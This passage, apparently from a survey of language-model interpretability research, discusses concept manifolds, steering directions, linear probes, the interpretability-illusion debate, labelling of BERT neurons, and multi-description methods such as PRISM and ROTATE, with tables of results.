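Moving a text towards a centre can also change properties other than the intended one. In the temperature example, a hot French text is at (6, 5). Moving it halfway to the lukewarm English centre gives (4.5, 2.5), which removes half of the information that the text is in French. Subtracting 3 along the temperature direction instead gives (3, 5), which keeps all of that information. This difference may help explain why MFA's texts were more relevant but usually less fluent. In Gemma's later layer, fluency averaged 0.86 with 32,000 clouds and 1.00 with the autoencoder.

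Like learning vector quantization, MFA assigns an unfamiliar input to the best available region even if none fits well. A large reconstruction error can reveal the poor fit.

### When a direction picks out a region

Some concepts have shapes that no single direction or cloud describes well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed in one continuous property, such as age, temperature or colour. The hidden states lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together, and the days of the week formed a loop. Moving a state gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses this structure.

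On such a curve, a direction-based unit can behave like a local one. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The dot product with Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the rest. A unit with a threshold of 0.7 is therefore active only for Wednesday, even though its formula makes it active for every point on one side of a flat boundary.

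Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoder features often work this way, each covering a small part of a curve. A compact group of features could describe the whole curve, and on artificial data this worked best when about four features were active at a time. In practice, autoencoders mixed the two solutions and produced many overlapping features that were hard to understand one by one.

The circle may also explain why steering with one feature can fail. Adding Wednesday's direction to the state for Monday gives a point in Tuesday's direction, but about 25% farther from the center than the circle is. Bhalla and colleagues propose that this kind of mismatch explains many disappointing results with autoencoders. They recommend looking for groups of related features but warn that features with mixed meanings make this unreliable.

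The effect of a direction can also depend on the text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that a direction that promotes a concept in one context may be poorly suited to another. It also finds that *linear probes*, directions fitted to detect a concept, often have little influence on the output. A direction can therefore detect a concept accurately without being the one the model uses. Restricting the probes to directions that can affect the output improved median steering by 17% to 118% across models, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

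In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that intervention methods such as DAS can change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. As with the steering tests of prototype language models, a successful intervention shows that a direction can control the output, but not that it normally does.

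### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Researchers commonly label a neuron or feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts may share a property that the neuron or feature does not track in general. This problem is the closest parallel in ordinary language models to prototype–input mismatch.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 of the final layer asked about the meanings of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with dates, and the sentences from novels described characters taking out or picking up objects. A label based on only one of these sources would have been clear but misleading.

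The researchers then had two annotators examine each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a *random* direction. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore no evidence that the neuron represents a concept. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

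Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from one region and have something in common. Readers attribute this shared property to the direction, although it belongs to the region.

Some directions in BERT did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection of sentences, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. Although 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, a label based on one collection will often fail on another. The study covers only one small model, mainly its final layer.

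### Giving each unit several descriptions

One remedy is to allow more than one label per unit. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1% of each unit's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning and have a language model describe each cluster. Their method is unrelated to the prototype language model that is also called PRISM.

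To test a description, a language model writes ten new texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares the best earlier method's score with the average and highest scores among the five descriptions.

| Units | Best single description | Average of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
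| Llama-3.1-8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, where scores for neurons rise by 0.12 to 0.21. That column reports the highest of five scores, which benefits from chance, while the earlier methods had only one attempt. The average score rose by only 0.01 for GPT-2 XL and fell for the other three models. The method can find a good description of a neuron, but a user who reads all five descriptions will also see poor ones. For autoencoder features, the method did not improve on the best existing descriptions.

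Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, find a neuron's concepts from its weights rather than from the texts that activate it most. Their method, ROTATE, searches near the neuron's weights for directions that strongly favour or suppress a small set of tokens, then hides those tokens and searches again. Each direction, called a *channel*, gets its own description, based on both the tokens and example texts.

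They tested these descriptions for *faithfulness* and *completeness*. For faithfulness, they checked whether new texts that fitted a channel's description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did. For completeness, they gave a language model each text that activated the neuron and had it pick the relevant channel's description from five options. The table gives the percentage of successes. The comparison uses the better of two ways to describe a neuron with autoencoder features.

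| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71 | 49 | 55 | 44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58 | 46 | 49 | 41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46 | 34 | 55 | 42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47 | 37 | 60 | 49 |

ROTATE improved faithfulness by 10 to 22 percentage points and completeness by 8 to 13. Even so, more than half of its descriptions for Gemma failed the faithfulness test.

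Removing a channel from a neuron's weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and barely changed it on other texts. The drop partly follows from the test's design, because Avrahamy and colleagues assign each text to the channel that best matches its hidden state. The small effect on other texts is more informative because it indicates that the channels are largely separate.

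The channel descriptions were also combined into a fuller description of each neuron and compared with descriptions based on top texts. On texts that activated a neuron strongly but ranked below its top 100, a language model chose ROTATE's description over that of the most elaborate top-text method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, ROTATE almost tied with a simpler method that combined top texts with the tokens the neuron's weights favour.
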